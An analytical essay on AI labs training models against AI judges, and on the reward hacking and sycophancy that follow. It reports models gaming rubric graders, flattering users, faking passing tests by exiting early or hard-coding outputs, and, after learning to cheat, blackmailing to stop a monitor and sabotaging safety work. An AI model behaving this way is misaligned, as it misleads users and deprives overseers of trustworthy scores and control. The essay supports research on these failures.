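The argument that competition favours gameable judges has three premises: most paid work is judgment-heavy, customers and investors reward gains they can see, and AI judges are the cheapest way to score judgment-heavy work. If all three are true, labs will train against judges before they know how much of the gain is real.

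### What labs sell and what grading costs

The premise about paid work is plausible, since managers, teachers and lawyers spend much of their day on things no program can mark. Toner's guess that automatic grading would reach only a small proportion of useful tasks also supports it. But labs can earn a great deal from a small part of the world's work. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's filing to sell shares to the public. That figure covers everything Anthropic sells, but the company has concentrated on coding, so much of the revenue probably comes from work that programs can at least partly check.

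Even customers who buy code care about qualities that take judgment to assess. In METR's study of open-source projects, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. So a lab that sold only to programmers would still have a reason to train on something besides tests.

There is better evidence that customers respond quickly to quality they can see. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45% in three months, which Mowshowitz considers slow for the company. He attributes this partly to customers disliking three of its Opus models while OpenAI's Astra impressed them, and also mentions a data-retention problem and a possible seasonal dip. None of these causes involves training against judges, but they show how soon a lab can lose ground to a rival. He also reports that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to competitors unless it "closes the loop", meaning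 it uses AI to build better AI.

Customers can see some gains more easily than others. Someone who buys code can run it to check whether it works. A research director can see at once that a memo is clear, thorough and confident, but won't know for two years whether the project it recommended was a good one. The market is therefore slowest to expose a bad judge in the kind of work where labs most need judges.

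Whether expert grading costs too much depends on the size of the training run. Suppose an expert takes half an hour to grade a memo and charges $150 an hour. Grading the more than five million attempts in R1-Zero's training would cost at least $375 million, while an AI judge at one cent per attempt would cost little more than $50,000. The 10,400 training steps would also take seven months of continuous grading, even if enough experts worked in parallel to grade each step's 512 attempts in half an hour. But Yin and colleagues made a small model much better at conversation with about 61,000 attempts, which experts could grade for about $4.6 million. A rich lab could afford that, so cost rules out expert grading only for the largest runs.

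### A choice between checks and a judge

Suppose a lab has time for one more training run before its next release. It could train on automatic checks, which cover 30% of its customers' tasks and would add 10 real points on those tasks. Or it could train on an AI judge, which can score 90% of the tasks. Training on the judge would raise the judge's scores by 8 points, but only 5 of those points would be real. The other 3 would come from answers that score higher with the judge without helping the customer.

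The table adds two more options. Judge B covers the same tasks but is easier to game. The option in the last row uses checks where they exist and judge A on the other 60% of tasks. Tasks that a reward doesn't cover stay as they were.

| Training reward | Average measured gain | Average real gain |
|---|---|---|
| Checks only | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 | 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 |
| Judge A only | 0.9 × 8 = 7.2 | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 |
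| Judge B only | 0.9 × 9 = 8.1 | 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 |
| Checks, with judge A elsewhere | 3.0 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.8 | 3.0 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.0 |

Judge A is a better choice than checks alone, even though more than a third of its measured gain is false. It would stop being better if fewer than about 3.3 of its 8 points were real, because 0.9 × 3.3 is about 3. A lab that sees only measured scores couldn't tell if that happened, because it would see 7.2 against 3.0 whether 5 of the points were real or none were.

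It is more worrying that a lab that tries several judges and keeps the one with the largest measured gain will choose judge B, which leaves customers worse off than checks alone would. This can happen even if nobody at the lab wants a gameable judge. Measured gains are partly real improvement and partly gaming, so choosing the largest tends to favour judges that are easy to game.

In practice labs can combine rewards, as in the last row, which has the largest real gain. Combining them also changes the break-even point, because once checks cover everything they can, adding judge A helps as long as any of its gain is real, ignoring the cost of the run. Competition is therefore more likely to make labs add judges to their checks than replace one with the other. Adding a judge can do harm if its real gain is negative, for instance because the model learns to give bad advice persuasively, or if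 the model learns habits that spread to checkable tasks.

### What labs have disclosed

To limit reward hacking in R1, released in January 2025, DeepSeek used neural reward models only on general requests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes rule-based verifiers and test cases as effective for tasks that are easy to verify, so DeepSeek still seems to use them there. For hard-to-verify tasks, it no longer uses reward models that turn an answer directly into a number. Instead, the model being trained judges its own attempts using rubrics, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve both its judging and its answers.

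This design is appealing partly because it could lower annotation costs. An ordinary reward model needs extensive human annotation, while DeepSeek says its new method needs only a small, varied set. The company also calls the resulting scores highly robust, but that matters only if they stay accurate while a model is being trained to raise them. Liu and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed set of answers can be a poor guide to this. A judge that shares its parameters with the model it grades may improve as the model does, but it is also likely to have the same blind spots.

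DeepSeek also replaced the final mixed stage of reinforcement learning. It now trains more than ten specialist models, each with prompts and rewards for its own domain, and then *distils* them into one: the final model writes its own attempts and learns to match the probabilities the specialists would give each next word. The final model isn't trained on the judge's score at this stage, but if a specialist has learned to game its judge, the final model can copy the habit.

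Other developers have described similar methods. Moonshot's Kimi K2 ranked its own drafts, and Google researchers used AI judges to train models for medical consultations. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies the method to models that search for sources and write long answers with citations. Its judge can give half marks on a criterion.

Anthropic has disclosed less about its rewards. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, its chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), writes that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems, write code, and be helpful, honest and harmless. No test suite can check honesty across ordinary conversations, so some of the reward probably comes from AI judges or reward models. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed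 to some recent incidents. A flawed environment could use either a program or a judge, so the report is a warning about careless rewards of both kinds.

Labs publish how many training environments they run, but not how much they spend on them. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once on a single cluster, each an isolated space where an agent can run code or use tools. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, from the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, describes labs as "laser focused" on scaling computing power for reinforcement learning. The number of sandboxes doesn't show how labs divide their spending between automated checks and AI judges. Heavy sandbox use suggests large investments in checkable work, because agents leave behind files and test results that a program can inspect, but an AI judge can read the same files.

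Competition also makes labs keep such details secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Although public disclosures establish that labs train against judges, they therefore don't establish the more important part of the argument, which is that competition has made labs accept worse judges than they otherwise would.

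### What could hold labs back

Profits from coding give labs a reason to keep investing in checks. The worked example counted every task equally, but a lab cares more about the tasks that bring in money. Suppose judge A covers 90% of revenue as well as 90% of tasks. If checkable tasks bring in more than 45% of revenue, checks alone produce more real improvement than judge A, weighted by revenue. But a lab looking at measured gains would prefer checks only if that share were above 72%. If the share were between 45% and 72%, the lab would choose the judge even though checks would serve its paying customers better.

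Labs can also build new checks. Raising the checks' coverage from 30% to 45% of tasks would match judge A's real gain of 4.5 points. Building checks takes longer than writing a prompt for a judge, but they remain useful for later models, and a rival can't easily copy them if the lab keeps them private.

Customers may eventually notice when a lab has trained its model to please a judge, and stop trusting it. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 after users complained that it flattered them. Flattery is fairly easy to recognise, and some users like it. A weak argument in a well-organised memo is harder to catch, so the risk of losing customers' trust deters labs less in expert work than in conversation.

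Expert grading is the most direct way for labs to find out whether their gains are real. Experts can audit the judge by scoring a sample of training attempts rather than all of them. If they compare 400 pairs of answers from before and after training, without knowing which is which, the share of pairs in which they prefer the later answer has a margin of error of about five percentage points. At $75 per comparison, that costs $30,000 per field, or $1.5 million for 50 fields, which is very little for a company earning billions of dollars a quarter.

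Such an audit would probably expose judge B. The experts in Goel and colleagues' study noticed a loss of feasibility that the training grader did not detect. An audit can't determine which project would have succeeded, and polish can mislead experts as well as AI judges. But an audit would make it much harder for a lab to use the excuse that it sees only measured scores. It is unclear whether a lab would delay a release if the audit went badly.

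Company law may give some labs more freedom to accept delays despite competition. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) says that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Directors could use that duty to justify a costly delay, but it doesn't oblige them to avoid any particular kind of reward. Mowshowitz reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators on its own, but will follow broader plans to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. Even so, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in late November Anthropic put off pre-training its next model by six weeks because of concerns about AI improving itself.

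These counter-pressures make it unlikely that labs will give up checks or ignore obvious gaming. The commercial argument is most convincing for advice whose quality even experts can't judge quickly, because the counter-pressures are weakest there and an AI judge has the least to learn from.

### Alignment research also needs judgment

Safety gives labs another reason to want models with better judgment. *Alignment research* tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and to check whether they do. Capabilities researchers can often measure success with a number, such as how fast a program runs or how many problems a model solves. There is no comparable number for whether a model would behave well when it believed nobody was watching. Alignment researchers have to decide which experiments would be informative, and whether good behaviour in a test reflects the model's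 goals or only its awareness of being tested.

If models become very good at checkable work but stay mediocre at judgment, they may speed up capability research more than alignment research. Suppose AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes alignment research only 1.3 times as fast. In one year, capability research makes what used to be 24 months of progress, and alignment research makes 15.6. Alignment falls 8.4 months behind, even though AI has helped both.

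The available measurements mainly cover capabilities. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*, reports METR's estimate that AI research and development at Anthropic was moving about twice as fast by October 2026, probably mainly because of AI automation. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, says the doubling concerns models' capabilities on "well-specified tasks". Kahn also reports that Anthropic did not let METR assess how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety research. The estimate is consistent with alignment research falling behind, but it doesn't show that this has happened.

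One reply is that much safety research can be checked. A program can record whether an attack gets past a model's safeguards. Researchers can plant a hidden flaw in a model and see whether a detection method finds it, or have one model attempt sabotage and count how often a monitor catches the attempt. AI that runs such experiments well could speed up safety work a lot. Capability research also needs judgment, since someone must choose which ideas to test in a large training run. The argument therefore overstates the difference between the two fields.

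Better judgment could also speed up both alignment and capability research without helping alignment catch up. Suppose it raises the pace of alignment research from 1.3 to 1.8 times normal, and that of capability research from 2 to 2.6 times. Alignment would then fall another 9.6 months behind each year instead of 8.4, even if models had become as good at judgment as they are at coding.

A model trained against a gameable judge might learn to write reassuring arguments that an AI system is safe. Bad code often fails when someone runs it, but a bad safety argument can go unnoticed until someone relies on it. The concern about alignment research is therefore a good reason to build more reliable judges and test them on arguments with planted errors, but not to train sooner on whatever judges are available.

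### Limits on perplexity

Agreements to slow AI development could change the kind of training that labs favour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed using perplexity as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pre-training loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower values of both mean better prediction.

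Pachocki argues that most AI methods use intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data. The proposal is for labs to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that they won't cross until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70.

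Kaplan replied in December that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It measures a model before reinforcement learning, so it misses everything the model gains afterwards. Faisal gives the figures for four OpenAI models, scored on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index:

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
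| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three losses are nearly the same because OpenAI built o1 and o3 on the same base model as GPT-4o, according to SemiAnalysis. Later training added 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. A rule barring models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan expects that a limit on pre-training alone would push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. He considers this a risk because reinforcement learning may be more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Faisal says the result could be smaller pre-trained models with heavier post-training. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that labs could also use the time to look for better training methods.

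Labs could do more reinforcement learning without using more AI judges by spending the extra effort on mathematics and code. But pre-training is one of the few ways to improve judgment-heavy work without a verifier, and a limit on pre-training would reduce that improvement. In the simple model used earlier, with 45% transfer, suppose a limit cuts the yearly gain that all work shares from 6 points to 3, and labs respond by raising the extra gain on checkable work from 8 to 10. Judgment-heavy work then improves by 7.5 points a year instead of 9.6, and its gap with checkable work grows by 5.5 points a year instead of 4.4. A lab that wanted to sell better advice would then have a stronger reason to train directly on judges' scores.

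Anthropic has a commercial interest in this debate. Davidmanheim points out that its models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models give the same word a probability of 1/64, but one splits it into two tokens and the other into three, their average perplexities per token are 8 and 4. A simple minimum on perplexity per token would therefore restrict Anthropic sooner. This doesn't weaken the comparison between GPT-4o and o3, which involves only OpenAI's models.

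Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, accept much of the criticism but still favour a limit. They consider it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing pre-trained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They also point out that labs could game perplexity, since a model that never used the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. They think auditors would probably catch blatant tricks, and that a limit that slows only pre-training is better than none, as long as it doesn't stop labs from agreeing to broader limits later.

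Kaplan proposes tracking models' overall capabilities after all training, along with their ability to evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A capability score would include gains from reinforcement learning that loss does not measure. But if Anthropic's version of the index resembles Epoch AI's, it draws mostly on checkable benchmarks. A limit on that score would restrain progress in mathematics and code more directly than in giving advice, and labs close to the limit could still compete by training on AI judges.

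## What training against judges does to approval-seeking and reward hacking

A judge that slightly favours agreement, confidence or length gives a model an easy way to raise its score, because adding a compliment to a memo takes much less skill than choosing a better project. *Approval-seeking* is a learned tendency to produce what the grader will like instead of what is true or useful. Its best-known form is *sycophancy*, agreeing with or flattering users even when they are wrong.

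### How a slight preference becomes a habit

Suppose the research director's request gives away a favourite project, which happens to be the wrong choice. The model endorses the favourite in 20% of its drafts, and the judge scores those drafts 0.5 points higher than the rest. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this kind of situation for the standard objective, which is the reward minus β times the divergence from the starting model. The model that maximises it gives each answer y to a request x the probability

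π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 0.5, a lead of 0.5 points multiplies the odds of agreement by e, about 2.7, and the share of agreeing drafts rises from 20% to 40%. With half the penalty (β = 0.25), it rises to 65%.

The starting rate matters too. A model that endorsed the favourite in 1% of drafts would do so in only about 3% after training with β = 0.5. Sycophancy therefore grows least on questions where the model already gives the same answer whatever the user thinks, and most where it could give either answer, which is common in judgment-heavy work.

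Shapira and colleagues trace the judge's preference for agreement to human annotators. If annotators favour answers that agree with them, a reward model trained on their choices learns to do the same. Such preferences were common in their experiments and shifted the model's behaviour in every configuration they considered. Even a reward model that prefers corrections on average can increase sycophancy under strong optimisation if it gives a few agreeing answers extremely high scores.

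The team also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop sycophancy from rising. Applying it requires knowing when the user is wrong, which is easy to check if the user has made an arithmetic mistake but hard if the user is a director who believes a favourite project will succeed.

### The over-optimisation law

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can push this kind of training before it backfires. They needed to know the true quality of a huge number of answers, and human ratings would have cost too much, so a large reward model stood in for human opinion. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, trained a language model against a small one, and tracked the score from the large one as the "true" reward. For reinforcement learning, the results fitted

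R(d) = d(a − b ln d),

where R is the gain in true reward and d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model. A higher a means a faster initial gain, and a higher b means that the gain runs out sooner. With a = 1 and b = 0.3, chosen for illustration, the curve looks like this:

| Distance from the starting model (d) | Gain in true reward |
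|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 2.6 |
| 10.3 | 3.1 (the peak) |
| 20 | 2.0 |
| 28 | 0 |

The gain peaks where its slope, a − b − b ln d, is zero, which is at d = e^(0.7/0.3), or about 10.3. It falls back to zero at d = e^(1/0.3), or about 28. Half of the maximum gain arrives by d = 2, so early results look excellent. The small reward model's score keeps rising after the peak, so a lab that watches only that score won't see the gain falling.

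Larger reward models had a lower b. Cutting b from 0.3 to 0.25 would move the peak to d = 20 and raise the best gain from 3.1 to 5.0. A penalty on divergence didn't improve the true reward at any distance. It had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. The formula can't hold very close to the starting model, where it implies infinitely fast improvement. The "true" reward also came from another reward model, which has its own errors.

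Later work gives stronger support for the rise and fall than for the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, but that a quadratic in d fits about as well. Correcting for length didn't remove overoptimization and may have made it worse.

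Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the result. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons, p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request, K the divergence allowed (d²) and σ the spread in the quality of answers, the largest achievable gain is roughly

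σ√(2 · min(K, ln(pM))).

Collecting more data raises this ceiling slowly. Increasing the number of relevant comparisons from 10,000 to a million raises ln(pM) from 9.2 to 13.8, and the ceiling by only 22%. Allowing more divergence than the data can support adds nothing and risks over-optimisation. The square-root-of-a-logarithm form closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons. Those experiments selected or reweighted the starting model's answers, which uses far less divergence than reinforcement learning, so the limit on K doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. But slow returns to data are discouraging for expert work, where each comparison is expensive.

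### What models learn from rubric graders

Rubrics are meant to make judges harder to game. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a seven-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak rubric grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three leading models from different companies, which took no part in training, marked the same answers against the same rubrics. Every 25 steps, the team measured the share of criteria newly credited by the training grader that all three outside models rejected.

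| Training grader | Field | New credits that the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | 39% at first, 65% by the end |
| Weak | Science | 63% at first, 75% by the end |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Before training, the weak grader wrongly credited only about 10% of all the medical criteria, but its mistakes made up a much larger share of what the model then learned. On HealthBench, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, a rise and fall like the one Gao and colleagues described. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end.

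More than a third of the false credits went to answers that met only part of a criterion. If the rubric requires the memo to compare the projects' costs and risks, for example, a careless grader may credit a memo that compares only the costs. In other cases, the grader inferred a claim that the answer never made, or credited an answer that was merely on the right topic.

The strong grader made fewer of these mistakes, but a second problem remained. The three outside models preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. The model had learned to include more, some of it false. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and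 less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted material.

AI judges usually favour long answers, so their preference for the untrained model's shorter ones is hard to dismiss as bias. This result seems to conflict with the research-planning experiment by Goel and colleagues, in which human experts preferred the trained model's plans. But that team limited the plans' length, used a strict grader and kept a version of the model from before the graders' scores clearly diverged. Rubric training can improve real quality if developers limit length and stop training early enough.

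### Which weakness a model finds first

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known weaknesses in a judge by making it give a bonus of 0.5 for particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a certain format. They trained a small model separately with each bonus on two sets of tasks, and the model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

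In the instruction-following runs, the model began exploiting the favoured words at about step 116, the format at 301 and self-praise at 478. It sooner exploited the features that had accompanied good answers more often early in training. Self-praise rarely had, so the model took longest to find it, but exploiting it did the most damage. The model's score on a strict instruction-following test fell from 31.7 before training to 23.7, while a copy trained without any bonus reached 33.3.

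Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, correctly predicted which flaw a model would exploit first. They used AI judges to compare answers to mathematics problems with an answer key. Some of these judges accept a lone opening brace, or just the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. They defined the *exposure* of each such string as the rate at which the model wrote it multiplied by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The model exploited a flaw in 12 of 36 runs. The first string it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but was the string the judge accepted most often in only six of them.

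The same reasoning applies to the memo. Suppose 20% of drafts open with unearned confidence, which the judge wrongly rewards 30% of the time, and 2% contain an invented citation, which the judge misses 90% of the time. The confident opening earns undeserved reward in 6% of drafts and the citation in 1.8%, so the confident opening will probably spread first. A lab that tested only the judge would worry more about the citation, because the judge misses it more often.

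A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to whether it would be exploited. On hard problems, one judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three of its runs, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one. Exploitation never occurred on easy problems. On hard ones, a false pass is often the only success in its group and therefore gets a large advantage, which is a reason to expect more gaming on tasks at the edge of a model's ability. The conditions were artificial because the team had first taught the model being trained to write the strings occasionally. Without that preparation, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps.

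### Approval-seeking that spreads to everyone

A model can also learn to please people who want reassurance, and then reassure people who don't. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had a small model talk with users simulated by another AI and rewarded it based on how good each user felt at the end. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, but the model couldn't see which ones.

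The team then tested the model on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers decide whether the writer was at fault. Before training, the model told 34% of the at-fault writers that they weren't in the wrong. Training with no validation-seeking users left this rate unchanged, and each 10-point increase in the percentage of such users raised it by 3 to 4 percentage points.

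The model became more willing to endorse all writers, whether or not they were at fault. It still endorsed those who weren't at fault more often than those who were, and it was no worse than before at telling the two groups apart. Endorsement of at-fault writers rose by 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong and by 13 points when they didn't, a difference that could be chance. A research director may therefore not get a frank memo even after asking for one.

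When the researchers told the model during training what each user wanted, it learned to endorse users who wanted validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and to be stricter with the others. Real users rarely say they want flattery, so the version in which the model isn't told what users want is closer to ordinary use.

This result came from one small model with simulated users, although the effect also appeared in a second model and with a reward that rated the whole conversation instead of the user's mood. Five of six publicly released empathy-trained models were also more likely than their starting models to endorse writers who were at fault and had asked for honesty. Those models differ from their starting models in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that empathy training caused the difference.

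### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-known case of approval-seeking in a product involved feedback from real users. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company had recognised the problem, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

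The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this change, combined with others involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The ratings were therefore probably one cause among several, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

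Before the release, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's automated evaluations looked good and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy, and it released the update. Its user trials relied partly on thumbs ratings and on which answer people preferred. A model that had learned in training to win a thumbs-up would do well in such a trial by doing the same thing.

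OpenAI afterwards added tests for sycophancy and promised that behaviour problems could block a release even when the metrics look good. The reward in this case came from people, so replacing AI judges with human ratings doesn't prevent approval-seeking if the ratings measure what people like in the moment.

### Passing tests without doing the task

Verifiers can be hacked too. *TritonRL* (Woo, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write fast programs for graphics processors in the Triton language. A test ran each program on five random inputs and compared the outputs with a reference program's. Models can pass this test without writing the required program in Triton. In one example, the Triton code only copied data, while a ready-made function from PyTorch, a software library, did the matrix multiplication that the model was supposed to program.

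The test passed because the output was correct, but the task was to replace the ready-made function. Two published models that other teams had trained specifically for Triton took this kind of shortcut more often than the general models they started from. Much stronger models also cheat on checkable work. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden tests during METR's evaluation.

Woo and colleagues fixed their reward with three checks. One rule required real Triton code, another flagged reliance on PyTorch, and an AI judge then read the program to decide whether it did the required task. With these checks, their model cheated much less than the other two specialised models. So even in programming, a reliable reward may need a judge to catch what the tests miss, and models could then learn to exploit the judge.

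### Noticing and repairing the two kinds of hack

Reward hacks are easier to confirm in code than in prose. The call to PyTorch is visible in the file, and once someone knows about the trick, they can write a rule to search every past answer for it. When a judge overrates a memo because of its tone, no single line reveals the error. Confirming it requires a more reliable assessment of the memo, which may have the same flaw.

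Suppose the training judge has approved 100 bad memos, and a second judge normally catches 80% of bad memos. If the two judges' mistakes are unrelated, the second will catch 80 of the 100. If it makes the same mistake as the first on 70 of them and catches 80% of the rest, it will catch only 24.

There is good evidence that evaluators can share a judge's errors. OpenAI tested its GPT-4o update partly with the same kind of feedback it had used as a reward. The self-praising model that Wang and colleagues trained for instruction following did much worse on the strict test but slightly outscored the cleanly trained copy on Arena-Hard, which uses an AI judge. Standard sycophancy and empathy tests barely detected the lowered bar that Zhang and colleagues found.

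Labs can avoid some of this overlap, however. Mahmoud and colleagues exposed the weak grader's mistakes using other AI models, without human experts. They exposed the rubric's flaws by taking the rubric away, so a lab can find a problem even with the same judge by changing its instructions. When a lab evaluates a model the same way it trained it, gaming a judge is harder to detect than gaming a test.

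Fixing one weakness in a judge can also lead the model to exploit another. Lyu and colleagues blocked one string by rule in each of four runs, and the model found another in all four. More general repairs try to make the judge harder to exploit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the rubric from the grader at each step, so the training target keeps changing. Leaving out 30–50% of the criteria worked best, and raised scores from a stronger judge by up to 3% on a hard medical benchmark and 7% on research questions. *RubricArmor* (2026) fixes defects in the rubric before training starts. Mahmoud and colleagues decide when to stop training without an outside panel by measuring how much the model's answers still change when it can see the rubric. In each run, this method picked a stopping point within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores.

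### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking can also affect how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the reward. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers published *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a study of models trained on coding tasks whose tests they could cheat. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models that learned to cheat also began to reason about harmful goals, sabotage safety research and pretend to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*, because training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces others.

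The most reliable remedy in that study was *inoculation prompting*, telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable. The model still cheats, but it is less likely to start misbehaving more generally. A likely explanation is that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other kinds of wrongdoing, and that cheating with permission doesn't carry this association.

Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and 103 coding problems. They made the tests wrong so that an honest solution would fail, and gave the model hints about how to cheat, either by making the program exit before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into the code. The models that learned these tricks used them nearly every time by the end of training.

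The researchers then put the models in unrelated situations. In one, the model could use blackmail to stop the launch of a system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat misbehaved more than models that hadn't. Inoculated models also cheated, but they misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to cheat.

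The remedy isn't fully reliable. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide this kind of misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model by first training it on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as harmless. The model endorsed that view when questioned, even under pressure, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that hadn't seen the documents, so asking the model about its beliefs was a poor way to predict how later training would change it.

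All of these models cheated on code tests, so emergent misalignment is a reason for concern about verifiers as well as judges. This weakens the claim that gaming a judge is simply worse than gaming a verifier. Neither study tested whether learning to please a judge also causes emergent misalignment. It might not, because writing an agreeable memo looks much less like cheating than making a program exit early. But inoculation would also be harder with a judge. Developers can tell a model during training that it may make programs exit early, but they often don't know which of a judge's preferences are mistakes.

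### Christiano's warnings

In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training on human preferences, argued that machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure but helps less with goals they can't. For example, training a system to persuade people is easier than training it to help them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. Companies and governments would adopt such systems because the measured results would be good, and pursuing those results would gradually displace the real goals. He also warned that training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake.

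The experiments with judges give the first part of this argument some support. Rubric scores rose while factual correctness fell, and users liked a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. One could reply that people notice such problems and improve their measures, as OpenAI did within days. Christiano expected this and argued that such corrections would work until the systems became too complex for people to see what was going wrong.

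By November 2026 Christiano was far more alarmed. In the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (quoted in Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

In an interview, Paul Christiano estimated the risk of AI takeover over the next year at about 10%, and the chance of superintelligence in that time at about one in three (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board but was speaking for himself. He thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control. He wants labs to stop improving their algorithms now, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member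 puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*.

These probabilities are one expert's judgment, and they depend on much more than reward hacking. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton has called a 10% risk of human extinction "a not unreasonable estimate", but agreement between experts doesn't measure the risk. A takeover would require models to pursue their own goals over long periods and overcome people who tried to stop them, and none of the experiments here tested that. Most of the hacks were crude, and many disappeared when researchers used a stronger judge or stopped training sooner.

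There is also some evidence that more capable models don't automatically game a judge more. Gao and colleagues found that a larger language model reached its peak at almost the same distance from its starting point as a smaller one. Mahmoud and colleagues saw the same pattern of exploitation in models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. If that held for frontier models, a judge that improved along with them could keep gaming under control. But the models in both studies are small by current standards, and a much stronger model could find weaknesses that they missed.

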